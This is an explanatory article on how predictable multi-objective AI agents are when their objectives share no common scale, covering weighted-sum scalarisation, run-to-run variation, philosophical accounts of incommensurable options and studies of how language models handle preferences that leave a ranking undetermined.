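# Predictability of AI outputs when objectives share no common scale

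## Agents with several objectives, and the ways their outputs can vary

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses actions to achieve a goal, such as a planner that steers a car, a controller that opens and shuts the gates of a dam, or a language model that answers customers and issues refunds. Most such agents have more than one goal. The car should be safe but should also arrive, and the dam should generate electricity without flooding the shore or leaving the fields downstream short of water. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, argue that most real decision problems have this form, even though most algorithms optimise a single number. Many pairs of objectives have no agreed exchange rate. For example, there is no accepted figure for how much delay a given cut in accident risk is worth. Two options may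 then be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and yet they are not equally good. An agent's predictability in such a case is how far anyone can foresee what it will do.

### How an agent learns what to do

Many agents learn by trial and error, through a method called reinforcement learning. The agent acts on its environment, which is everything outside the agent that its actions affect, and receives a number called the reward. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) explains that designers reward desirable actions and punish undesirable ones, and the agent learns from its successes and failures.

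The agent learns a policy, a rule for picking an action in each situation. Hayes and colleagues write a policy as a function π(s, a), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s. The value of a policy is the expected sum of the rewards the agent collects by following it, with later rewards counting somewhat less than earlier ones. Training searches for a policy with a high value.

In most current systems, a neural network represents the policy. The network is a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on learned numbers called network parameters. A large model has billions of them. Training starts from random values and adjusts them a little at a time. Chance also enters through the order of the training data and, in reinforcement learning, through the actions the agent happens to try. A computer calculates the random-looking numbers behind these choices from one starting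 number, the random seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence.

The seed controls different things in different experiments. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025), the seed fixed both the starting parameters and the data order in one set of experiments, and only the starting parameters in the others. *The FID Lottery* (2026), a study of an image-generating model, separated three sources of chance: the starting parameters, the data order, and the random noise that this kind of training adds at every step. The standard deviation of the model's quality score across seeds was 0.438 when all three varied, 0.336 when only the noise varied, 0.294 when only the starting parameters varied, and 0.221 when only the data order varied. The study also included 24 training runs with all three fixed, which left only tiny rounding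 differences between processors. These differences did not account for the spread.

### One total from several scores

When an agent has several objectives, its reward is a list of numbers, one for each objective, and so is the value of its policy. One policy can then score higher than another on safety but lower on speed, whereas single numbers would always rank or tie them. Hayes and colleagues state that the lists give only a partial ordering, so picking the best policy requires further information about priorities.

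Designers usually supply that information by scalarisation, which turns the list into one number. The common method is a weighted sum:

total = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + … + wₙ × scoreₙ

Each w is an objective weight, which sets how much one objective counts in the total. The weights are positive and add up to 1. Suppose a driving policy scores 0.9 on safety and 0.5 on speed, and the weights are 0.7 and 0.3. Its total is 0.63 + 0.15 = 0.78. Other scalarisations exist, such as taking the worst score, but *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes linear ones as by far the most popular for problems of this type.

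*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes how engineers usually set objective weights in automated driving. At every time step, a planner compares candidate trajectories by a single cost that combines safety, comfort, progress, lane-centring and energy use. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios, and no one claims that the results express a defensible ethical judgment about how to distribute risk. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) reports that choosing weights by trial and error is nearly universal, even among expert practitioners.

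Hayes and colleagues object that this leaves the engineer to guess both what the people affected want and what behaviour a given number will produce. The second guess matters more for prediction. An engineer who wants twice the power from a plant cannot rely on doubling the objective weight on power, because the relation between objective weights and results may well be non-linear. A single total also hides the reasons for a choice. In their example, a household robot has smashed a vase, and its owner asks why it did not swerve. A robot with one total can report only that swerving would have scored 3.451 lower. With separate scores, it could report that swerving would have raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5%, a reason the owner could assess.

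Machine-learning writers use "weights" for two different things, so the claim that a small change in the weights alters behaviour is ambiguous. Mone and colleagues mean objective weights when they warn that "small changes in the weights can induce drastically different policies". Hydari and Iqbal (2026) mean network parameters when they list "the model weights" among the things that must stay fixed for a run to repeat exactly, in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run. People choose the objective weights, which are usually few and each have a plain meaning. Network parameters are vastly more numerous, and training sets them without anyone choosing their individual values. In a planner like the one in Wang's driving example, every decision uses the objective weights directly, so changing one can change the next trajectory. In a typical learned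 agent, they affect behaviour only through the reward during training, so changing them afterwards does nothing unless someone retrains the agent.

### What it means to predict an agent

*Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, 2026) is the most general treatment of the subject. It defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate an AI system's validity, its term for measurable results such as correctness or safety. A passenger in a self-driving car, for example, needs to foresee whether the car will arrive safely, not each turn of the wheel. Zhou and colleagues imagine six self-driving cars that each succeed on 62.5% of journeys. One car's failures can be predicted from the bends in the road alone, and another's from the fog alone. The failures of two others follow no simple pattern in either. A passenger could therefore plan around the failures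 of some cars but not others.

Their formal measure is of unpredictability. Take a range of cases, each consisting of a task i, a system s and a user u, with result v. Take also a family F of forecasters that one can afford to build, and a rule S that penalises bad forecasts. Then

unpredictability = the minimum, over forecasters p̂ in F, of the expected value of S(p̂(V | i, s, u), v).

It is the average error of the best feasible forecaster. A better forecaster or more information can remove part of that error, but the rest is irreducible. If a car arrives safely on 70% of journeys that no forecaster can tell apart, the best forecast is 0.7, and its squared error still averages 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

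A system can also be predictable without being good. Zhou and colleagues consider a system that sends consumer complaints to one of five departments. Its predictability is 1 if it always picks the right department or always picks a wrong one, because anyone can foresee whether it will succeed. They give a system that picks at random a predictability of 0.20. This seems inconsistent with their own definition, since a forecaster who always predicted failure would be right 80% of the time. Even so, they are right that randomness inside a system adds uncertainty that no forecaster can remove.

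This notion of predictability needs narrowing for agents whose objectives share no scale. In the driving case, Zhou and colleagues let validity combine all the utilities and costs that people care about. That combination is a scalarisation, and these agents' objectives have no agreed scalarisation. One can still try to foresee which option the agent will pick. Predictability in this sense is how well someone can foresee an output from the input, the stated objectives and the training recipe (the data, the algorithm and its settings). The definition leaves out the finished model because anyone who had it could run it and see the output. Zhou and colleagues caution that an agent's full behaviour is harder to forecast than its validity, though a choice among a few named options involves much less to predict than a full record of behaviour.

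### Four ways to repeat a decision

If the same input, objectives and recipe can lead to different outputs, a forecaster who knows only those three things cannot always be right. How often the outputs differ depends on what one repeats.

| Repetition | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the same model again | The random draws made while answering, and small rounding errors | Network parameters, objective weights, recipe |
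| Retraining with a new seed | The seed, and through it the network parameters | Objective weights, recipe |
| Retraining with slightly different objective weights | The objective weights, and through them the network parameters | The rest of the recipe, and the seed if the experimenter holds it fixed |
| Slightly altering the network parameters | The network parameters, directly | The objective weights and recipe of the original training |

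Differences between repeated answers of one model are sampling variation. Hydari and Iqbal explain how this arises in language models, which write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model scores every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and uses them to draw the next token at random. In an agent, one different token can lead to a different action. Given the same customer message, a support agent may ask a clarifying question in one run, check the account in another, and recommend passing the case to a human in a third. Given the same input, a step gives the same result each time if the operator fixes the state of the random-number generator and the numerical environment. But a web page or database can still change between runs, and an agent that reads the changed version has in effect received a different input.

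Outputs often still vary when the operator turns the random draw off and always takes the highest-scoring token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why. Computers round, so the order of an addition matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds. One user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. A summary with the same title on OpenAI's community forum reports a test that ran one prompt 1,000 times. Standard software produced 80 different answers, and software that kept the order of addition constant produced one. These rounding errors are tiny, so they matter only when the top two scores are nearly equal. They may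 then change which token is chosen, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026).

Training-run variation is the difference in behaviour between models trained by the same recipe with different seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) gives an example from fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Only the seed changed between runs, while the data, settings and number of steps stayed the same. The models answered without random sampling, so any spread in the results had to come from training. The study calls this spread "the distribution of results produced by doing nothing at all", and any claimed improvement has to be compared with it. An ordinary accuracy test can miss this variation. In the experiments of *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), different starting parameters and data orders left accuracy on familiar kinds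 of data unchanged but altered how the models handled unfamiliar ones.

Retraining an agent with slightly different objective weights changes the goal of the training as well as its outcome. Mone and colleagues say that such small changes can yield drastically different behaviour. However, a retrained agent might have behaved differently even with the old weights, because of a different random seed. An experimenter can separate the two causes by comparing many seeds under each setting.

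An engineer can change a model's network parameters without retraining it from scratch, for example by rounding them to fewer digits to save memory, fine-tuning the model briefly on new data, or adding a little noise to see what happens. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that cloud providers may silently put a new version or a fine-tuned variant behind an unchanged model name. A customer who thinks they are asking the same model again may then be comparing outputs from two different sets of parameters.

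### Three rules for allocating organs

Donor organ allocation is one example. When a liver becomes available, somebody has to decide how far it may travel. Sharing livers widely gives the sickest patients a chance wherever they live, but long journeys harm the organ and cost money. Wang describes a study by Bertsimas and colleagues, who simulated hundreds of allocation policies on historical US registry data. One candidate policy ranks all patients in the country by medical urgency, minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor hospital. Once adopted, such a rule determines every allocation, but choosing among the rules is harder. For each rule, the researchers recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions, transport distance and the spread of transplants across levels of severity, and left the decision to the policy community.

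Suppose an agent trained to save lives and to treat regions fairly has to make that decision, with three rules to choose from. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Rule | Lives saved | Regional fairness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.62 | 0.55 |

Without weights on the objectives, options have no total scores to compare, but one option may still dominate another by scoring at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. An option that no other dominates is called Pareto-optimal. Rule A saves the most lives (0.80) but is the least fair (0.40). Rule B is the fairest (0.72) but saves the fewest lives (0.50). Rule C is between them on both lives saved (0.62) and fairness (0.55). In every pair, the rule that saves more lives is less fair, so none dominates another and all three are Pareto-optimal.

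## Incommensurable options and how to test for them

None of the three organ rules dominates another, but one could still be better overall. If saving lives matters far more than regional fairness, rule A is better than rule B. The two rules could also be equally good. If neither is better and they are not equal, they are incommensurable. Joseph Raz used the word in this sense in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), and much of the later debate starts from his book. His example is a person who could succeed as a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, yet they do not seem exactly equal in value.

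### A relation between options

Incommensurability holds between options, not between objectives. In Wang's example, a shopper chooses between a bundle of 3 apples and 4 oranges and a bundle of 1 apple and 7 oranges. Apples differ in kind from oranges whatever the shopper thinks, but some shoppers will prefer one of the bundles and others will be indifferent. The bundles are incommensurable only for a shopper who neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them.

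Options that differ in kind are often easy to compare. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, points out that no unit measures what both an apple pie and a lifetime achievement add to someone's well-being, but the achievement clearly adds more. Chang calls any pair without a common unit incommensurable, even if one is obviously better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2025) and Wang use the word in Raz's narrower sense.

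Incommensurability in this sense conflicts with Completeness, a standard axiom of decision theory. Write x ≽ y for "x is at least as good as y". Completeness requires that for every pair of options x and y,

x ≽ y or y ≽ x (or both).

Under the completeness axiom, for any two options x and y, either x is at least as good as y (x ≽ y), or y ≽ x, or both. If only x ≽ y holds, x is better. If both hold, the options are equally good. If neither holds, they are incommensurable, and a single such pair makes the axiom false. No single total can then represent how good the options are, because any two totals are either equal or one is higher. Economists usually state the axiom for an agent's preferences and philosophers for value, but the logic is the same.

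A choice can also be difficult because facts are missing, but that is a different kind of difficulty. The best-known example comes from Jean-Paul Sartre. During the German occupation of France, a student of his had to choose between joining the Free French Forces and staying with his mother, who badly needed him. He could not know how much he would contribute to the war or how his mother would cope without him. Wang imagines that he could have predicted both exactly. The choice would still have been hard, because those facts do not determine how much fighting the Nazis counts against caring for a parent.

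Options can also be incommensurable when little is at stake. Wang's other example is a choice between a holiday in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture, and one in Lisbon, which is cheaper. Conversely, the options in a terrible choice may be equal. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a concentration camp forces a mother to choose which of her two children will live. Andersson and Herlitz (2022) note in *Value Incommensurability* that the two outcomes may be equally bad, so the horror of the choice does not prove that the outcomes are incommensurable.

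### The small improvement test

Someone who prefers neither of two options may regard them as equal or as incommensurable. The small improvement test is meant to distinguish these cases. Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and Raz later treated it as the mark of incommensurability. The test uses two options, A and B, and a slightly better version of A, written A+.

1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
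2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good, and since neither is better, they are incommensurable.

The conclusion depends on transitivity, the principle that if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z. Suppose A and B were equally good. Since A+ ≽ A and A ≽ B, it would follow that A+ ≽ B. If B ≽ A+ also held, then A ≽ B and B ≽ A+ would give A ≽ A+, which is false because A+ is better than A. So A+ would be better than B, which contradicts the third premise.

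If two options are equal, any improvement to one makes it better than the other. A £10 note and two £5 notes are worth the same, and adding a penny to either side makes that side worth more. The options facing Sartre's student were not equal in this way, because he would probably still have had no preference if he had learned that he could contribute slightly more to the war than he thought.

The improvement has to be relevant to what is being compared. Chang warns that philosophers sometimes "improve" an option by adding a dollar or a beach holiday, which may have nothing to do with the question. If the question is which dessert tastes better, adding cream is a relevant improvement, but putting a coin beside the plate is not.

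### Admissible objective weights

To test the organ rules, we need a way to say when one rule is better overall. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, trace typical cases of incommensurability to criteria with no fixed exchange rate. In such cases, there is a range of admissible objective weights, and no single weighting is correct. A weight of 0.99 on lives saved, for example, falls outside this range because it would make regional fairness count for almost nothing.

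Suppose that any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is admissible for lives saved, and fairness gets the remainder. One rule is better than another if its total is at least as high at every weight in the range and higher at one or more. In the totals below, A+ is rule A with its scores raised from (0.80, 0.40) to (0.82, 0.42).

| Weight on lives saved | A | A+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.632 |
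| 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.620 | 0.610 |
| 0.6 | 0.640 | 0.660 | 0.588 |

At a weight of 0.4, B beats A by 0.632 to 0.56, but at 0.6, A beats B by 0.64 to 0.588, so neither rule is better than the other. A+ is better than A because it scores higher on both objectives. But B beats A+ at 0.4, by 0.632 to 0.58, so A+ is not better than B. All three premises hold, so A and B are incommensurable.

A larger improvement would have changed the result. B's greatest lead over A is 0.072, so raising both of A's scores by 0.08 would put A ahead at every admissible weight. The test can therefore miss cases of incommensurability. If the admissible weights ran only from 0.51 to 0.52, B would still lead at one end and A at the other, but an improvement of 0.02 would put A ahead throughout. An improvement that puts one option ahead doesn't show that the options were equal, because a smaller improvement might not have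 done so. Raz's wording allows for this, because he asks only whether some possible improvement would leave the improved option no better than the other.

Decision theorists express the same idea with a set of utility functions, each of which gives every option a number. For a set U,

x ≽ y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U.

Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without Completeness in 1962. In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that preferences over gambles that satisfy the other standard axioms have a representation of this form. For the organ rules, each admissible weight w gives one function, u(x) = w × lives saved + (1 − w) × fairness. A's total minus B's is 0.62w − 0.32. Because this is linear in w, checking the two ends of the range shows whether one rule scores higher throughout.

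Narrowing the set of weights can increase the number of pairs it ranks. With a single weight, every pair is ranked or tied, so Completeness holds. If the set includes every weight from 0 to 1, one rule is better than another only if it dominates the other. The range from 0.4 to 0.6 ranks some pairs that dominance doesn't, but it doesn't rank A and B.

### Rival explanations

Philosophers agree that many choices seem to fit the pattern of the small improvement test, but they disagree about why. Raz thinks nobody can compare such options at all. Suppose someone offers you a large sum to leave your spouse for a month. Raz thinks only people who believe companionship is incommensurable with money are capable of companionship.

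Chang's main objection to incomparability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia sets out, is an argument by small steps. It is hard to say whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the one before, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. She holds that a small change in one respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable. Working back up the series, she concludes that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too. Since neither is better and they are not equal, she says they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good.

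The argument is weakest in its reliance on small steps. Luke Elson has asked whether it is a version of the paradox of the heap, in which taking away one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else. The organ rules show the difficulty. If A's fairness stays at 0.40 and its score for lives saved drops to 0.72, A still beats B at the weight of 0.6, by 0.592 to 0.588, so the two are incommensurable. If the score drops to 0.71, A loses at that weight, by 0.586 to 0.588, and B is better at every weight. If incommensurable options are incomparable, as Raz thinks, a change of 0.01 can make the difference between comparable and incomparable, which Chang rules out. If they are on a par, the same change makes the difference between parity and being worse, and it is not obvious why that is easier to accept.

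John Broome's chapter in Andersson and Herlitz's book explains incommensurability as vagueness. "Better than" is vague, like "bald", and can be made precise in many ways, called sharpenings. A claim is definitely true only if it is true on every sharpening. If each admissible weight is a sharpening, then at each weight either one rule is better or the two are equal, but it is indefinite which. The first premise of the small improvement test is then not definitely true. Gustafsson (2013) argues that the test fails because some of its comparisons might be indeterminate in this way, and *The small improvement argument* (2008) concludes that the test does not distinguish incomparability from vagueness. The organ rules support this conclusion, since the totals in the table are the same whether one thinks that A and B are incomparable or that "better" is vague.

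Broome once relied on a general principle about comparisons to rule out anything except vagueness, but he now accepts that it has counterexamples. He puts more weight on the fact that the student's case for leaving gets steadily stronger as the journey to Britain gets safer, even before leaving is definitely better. Vagueness explains this easily, because leaving is better on more and more sharpenings. If leaving were definitely neither better nor worse than staying, nor equally good, across a range of cases, it would be less clear what was getting stronger. Broome calls this evidence inconclusive.

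Chang replies, in her own chapter of the book, that people can settle vague questions by decree but not hard choices. If it is vague whether a man is bald, we can decide to count him as bald, and nothing is left to find out. Someone who decrees that investment banking is a better career than interior design has not settled whether it is. Her point seems to hold for the organ rules too. An official who announces a weight of 0.5 makes B the winner by 0.610 to 0.600, but has given no reason to think that B is better.

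Hájek and Rabinowicz explain incommensurability in terms of what people may reasonably prefer. A is better than B if A ranks higher in every permissible preference ordering, and the two are incommensurable if permissible orderings disagree. They measure degrees of incommensurability by the proportion of permissible orderings that favour each option. For the organ rules, one could measure the share of the weight range that favours each rule. A beats B at weights above about 0.516, or 42% of the range, and A+ beats B over 58%. The small improvement brings A closer to being better than B without making it better. So vagueness is not the only way to explain the gradation that Broome describes.

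However, the proportions depend on how the admissible range is described. It can also be described by an exchange rate, meaning how many points of fairness one point of lives saved is worth. That rate runs from 0.67 to 1.5, and A beats B over 52% of it, so the same values now seem to favour A slightly instead of B. *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, a 2024 paper in *Philosophical Studies*, raises a different objection. Hájek and Rabinowicz introduced degrees to resist an argument that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives, and the paper contends that they can do so only by accepting serious drawbacks. This objection affects their population ethics more than their account of hard choices.

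Forrester (2022), in *Epistemicism and Commensurability*, denies that any options are incommensurable. On his view, called epistemicism, one of any two good things is better or they are equally good, and options seem incommensurable because we do not know which. He argues that epistemicism posits less unexplained structure than its rivals and better explains where apparent incommensurability occurs. The ignorance concerns how values compare, so perfect predictions about the war and his mother would not have removed the student's ignorance. *Parity versus Ignorance*, another defence of epistemicism, describes such ignorance as irresolvable. If Forrester is right, at least one premise of the small improvement test is false whenever the test seems to show that options are incommensurable.

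Chang's dessert example is the hardest case for this view. You taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but it still does not taste better than the sorbet. You are the authority on what tastes better to you right now, so it is hard to see what you could be ignorant of. Chang extends her conclusion by analogy to cases like organ allocation, but the example is less convincing there because nobody has that kind of authority.

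### Picking arbitrarily

Whether someone who cannot rank A and B may choose by tossing a coin depends partly on what rational choice requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes two standards. Optimisation requires an option at least as good as every alternative, which neither A nor B is. Amartya Sen's weaker standard, maximisation, requires only that no alternative be better, a condition both A and B meet. Raz reaches a similar result, because he thinks the reasons for each of two incommensurable options are enough to justify choosing it.

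Chang thinks that no choice between truly incomparable options can be justified, but that either choice is justified when the options are on a par. The chooser can also commit to one option instead of just picking it. By committing himself to his mother, for example, the student could give himself a new reason to stay. Chang accepts that people sometimes drift into an option without any such commitment.

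She also argues that if hard choices were merely indeterminate, it would always be rational to settle them arbitrarily. Broome concludes more cautiously that permissibility comes in degrees, so an arbitrary choice may be only borderline permissible, and leaving becomes more permissible as the journey gets safer. Hájek and Rabinowicz hold that it is permissible to prefer either option, and a choice that follows such a preference seems acceptable too. Epistemicism implies that a coin toss may land on the worse option, but if the ignorance cannot be resolved, further thought would not reduce that risk.

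Whether a coin toss is appropriate also depends on the stakes. Wang finds it entirely appropriate for choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona but often inappropriate for a choice like the student's. The small improvement test cannot explain this difference, since both pairs pass it.

Repeated picking can also leave someone worse off. Suppose an official picks B over A+ on Monday and A over B on Tuesday. Neither pick is definitely worse than its alternative, yet she ends up with A when she could have had A+. Broome discusses the same problem for Sartre's student. On his account, A+ beats B at every weight above about 0.484, and B beats A at every weight below about 0.516, so at least one of the two picks was a mistake at every admissible weight, although it is indefinite which.

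If A and B are definitely unranked, each pick was permissible on its own, so it is harder to say what went wrong. Rabinowicz answers that the picks imply circular preferences, which are not permissible. Broome objects that the official may have reconsidered overnight and changed her preference, which need not be irrational. An official who used the same weight on both days would avoid the loss, whatever the weight.

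## Whether an optimising agent can recognise a hard choice

Wang argues that today's AI agents can neither identify nor resolve hard choices, and calls these failures the Identification Problem and the Resolution Problem. People can often identify a hard choice by distinguishing it from a tie and from a choice with a clear winner. An official who cannot rank rules A and B, for example, knows that she cannot. People can also often resolve a hard choice by deliberating until they prefer one option. Ruth Chang and Bryce Goodman had already complained that AI design leaves no room for hard choices. Wang's argument is more specific because it traces the failure to optimisation itself.

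### The argument from optimisation

The argument for the Identification Problem has four premises.

1. An optimising agent with several objectives either combines them in a single total or lists the Pareto-optimal options.
2. A single total ranks or ties every pair of options, so it cannot represent any pair as incommensurable.
3. A list of Pareto-optimal options can contain incommensurable pairs, equal pairs and clearly ranked pairs, and does not show which are which.
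4. No later step in the agent's processing separates them.
5. Therefore the agent cannot identify a hard choice.

The premise about single totals is the most secure. An agent that puts an objective weight of 0.5 on lives saved gives A a total of 0.600 and B a total of 0.610, so it chooses B. It would also choose B if B were better at every admissible weight, so its choice doesn't show whether the decision was hard. The margin, which is the gap in total score between the best option and the next best, doesn't show this either. B beats A by 0.010, but so does a copy of A with both scores raised by 0.01, and choosing that copy over A is easy because it is better on both objectives.

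A theorem about rewards supports the same premise. Many researchers in reinforcement learning accept the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling and colleagues (2022) work out what conditions a preference must meet for a reward to express it, without affirming or refuting the hypothesis. As *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) summarises the result, a reward that depends only on the current step can represent a preference over policies if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms. Four of them, including Completeness, come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. The fifth, Temporal γ-indifference, concerns how the preference treats delay.

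*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward function cannot encode goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable options. A designer with incomplete preferences can still write a reward function, but it will express a complete preference, with trade-offs that the designer never endorsed.

Listing the Pareto-optimal options avoids choosing an exchange rate, but it leaves too much undecided. In Wang's example of choosing between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, both options are Pareto-optimal if cake counts as an objective, yet nobody finds the choice hard. Similarly, an organ rule that scored 0.30 on lives saved and 0.41 on fairness would be slightly fairer than A, so A would not dominate it, but A would have a much higher weighted score at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6. Equally good options can be Pareto-optimal too. A shopper may be indifferent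 between 3 apples with 4 oranges and 1 apple with 7 oranges, but neither bundle dominates the other because each has more of one fruit.

The premise about later steps is the weakest of the four. Engineers could add a step that compares the Pareto-optimal options at every admissible weight, and Wang later proposes something very similar. So the argument shows that agents of the usual design cannot identify hard choices, but it leaves open whether other optimising agents could.

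### Uncertainty as a signal

One might instead look for signs of hesitation in the agent's policy. Policy entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its probability over its options. For two options with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy of a choice between two options is 1 bit for an even split, about 0.47 bits for a 90 to 10 split, and 0 for certainty. Wang objects that high entropy does not show that the options are incommensurable, since an even split may also mean that they are equal or that the agent has not learned which is better.

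Low entropy is also an unreliable sign that a choice is easy. An agent that has learned to maximise the total at a weight of 0.5 will choose B almost every time, so its entropy will be close to 0 even though A and B are incommensurable.

Wang does not think failing to recognise hard choices is bad in every system. Ordinary computer programs have never recognised them either, and few people have complained. A car that stopped to hand every hard choice to its driver would be dangerous. But AI agents are often more general than older programs and work under less supervision, so the failure matters more in them.

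Wang worries mainly that an optimising agent's inability to recognise hard choices blocks alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human intentions and values. Even if all the experts agreed, with complete certainty, that several weightings of efficiency and fairness are permissible, an agent with one fixed weighting would misrepresent their view. Wang also thinks people would be right to hesitate before trusting such an agent, just as we would think something was wrong with Sartre's student if he had felt no difficulty in choosing between staying with his mother and going to war.

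### What choices reveal

Developers already train agents on records of human choices, so an agent might learn from people which choices are hard. Wang calls this approach unreliable, because different ways of choosing can leave the same record. A traveller who picks Lisbon over Barcelona may have preferred Lisbon all along, found the two incommensurable and picked one arbitrarily, or started without a preference and formed one by thinking about it.

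Repeated choices contain more information, but they can still mislead. Imagine an undecided official who draws a new weight at random from the range 0.4 to 0.6 before each choice. She picks A over B 42% of the time and A+, the slightly improved version of A, over B 58% of the time. A careless official always uses a weight of 0.5, so he has complete preferences, but he makes mistakes. Economists often describe such mistakes with the logit model, in which the probability of choosing x over y is

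P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(total of x − total of y) / τ)).

A larger τ means more mistakes. If τ is 0.031, the careless official also picks A over B 42% of the time and A+ over B 58% of the time. A developer who saw only these choices could not tell which official found the choice hard.

More data might distinguish the careless official from the undecided one. A+ beats A on both objectives, so the undecided official never picks A over A+, while the logit model predicts that the careless official does so 34% of the time. However, people may make few mistakes when one option is better on every objective and many when the objectives conflict. Such a careless official would be hard to tell from the undecided one. Wang says that choice behaviour alone cannot distinguish incommensurability from equality or uncertainty, which is right if "alone" means without assumptions about how people make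 mistakes.

A survey could offer "incommensurable" as an answer, alongside "equal". Wang doubts that respondents could use it reliably, because few people know the concept, and a panel of experts who did would not represent the public. Researchers could avoid the word by using the small improvement test, which asks people to compare A with B and then A+, a slightly better version of A, with B. This would take more questions, and someone who answered "no preference" both times might be unsure.

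Without such questions, an agent trained on arbitrary picks learns a preference from them. Developers commonly fit a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an output, by assuming that choices follow the logit formula. A reward model fitted to the undecided official's choices would score B slightly higher than A. An agent that maximised this score would choose B every time, although she chose A in 42% of cases.

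### Tests on language models

Language models complicate Wang's argument because they can write that a choice is hard. Wang replies that a model asked about Lisbon and Barcelona is playing the part of a traveller, not weighing objectives of its own. Developers train language models on several objectives, such as accuracy and harmlessness, but they combine these into a single score. The score settles the trade-offs, so the training does not teach the model to identify hard choices. Wang accepts that a model could in theory learn to predict which choices people find hard.

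Researchers can test whether a language model detects that a ranking is missing, whether or not the model really chooses. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) did this in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* with GPT-5.2, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Claude-4.5-Sonnet and the open-source model OSS-120B. They gave each model 30 queries of each question type. The preferences in the prompt determined the answers to some questions but not others.

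In one type of question, the models compared bundles of items. Suppose someone ranks four items in the order a, b, c, d. Her ranking does not settle whether she would prefer a and d together or b and c together, because a is better than anything in the second bundle but d is worse than both b and c. On almost every question like this, all four models ranked the bundles lexicographically, which means they favoured the bundle with the single best item and looked at the next best only to break a tie. They did so even when the favoured bundle had 1 item and the other had 20. The models said in only a few responses that this rule was an assumption.

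Some models also missed rankings that did exist. In another type of question, the models received a list of comparisons, such as "a is preferred to c" and "c is preferred to b", and had to compare two items that might be linked by a chain of these. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B often stopped searching too early and called items incomparable when a chain did link them. Claude-4.5-Sonnet and Gemini-2.5-Pro tended to make the opposite mistake. When there was no chain, they rejected the question as badly specified or used a shortcut, such as counting how many other items each one beat.

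Hosseini and colleagues also tried two ways of getting models to indicate when a question had no answer. Adding "if known" to the prompt helped on some tasks, and a multiple-choice format with the option "there is not enough information to decide" helped more. On the questions about chains, though, this format made Gemini-2.5-Pro better at identifying questions without an answer, but Claude-4.5-Sonnet began to choose the new option even for questions that had an answer.

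These results bear only indirectly on Wang's argument. In the bundle questions, the person may well have a complete ranking that the prompt leaves out, whereas Sartre's student would lack a preference even if he knew all the facts. Still, a model that fills a gap in someone's stated preferences with a rule of its own, usually unstated, is unlikely to report that the person has no preference at all. All four models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

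Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, seem to find the opposite of incommensurability. They offered twelve models pairs of investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, and told the models to reply with "A or B only". They scored the models on six axioms of rational choice, including Completeness. Six models scored 1.000 after rounding, and four more scored at least 0.96. The lowest scores were 0.902 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.758 for Llama 3.1 70B.

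However, the test measured something else. Its score for completeness is

completeness = P(first token is "A") + P(first token is "B").

The score is the probability that the model replies with one of the labels offered. A model that chose A or B with equal probability on every question would score 1. A model that began its answer with an asterisk for formatting would score lower, although the asterisk has nothing to do with its preferences. Buchanan and Foster acknowledge that they are measuring whether the model keeps to the options offered. A model that found two portfolios incommensurable could have reported this only by disobeying the instruction, and the score would not have distinguished that reply from one that began with an asterisk.

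The study's direct readings of the open models' token scores did not help either, because these scores rank or tie every pair of options, just as a single total does.

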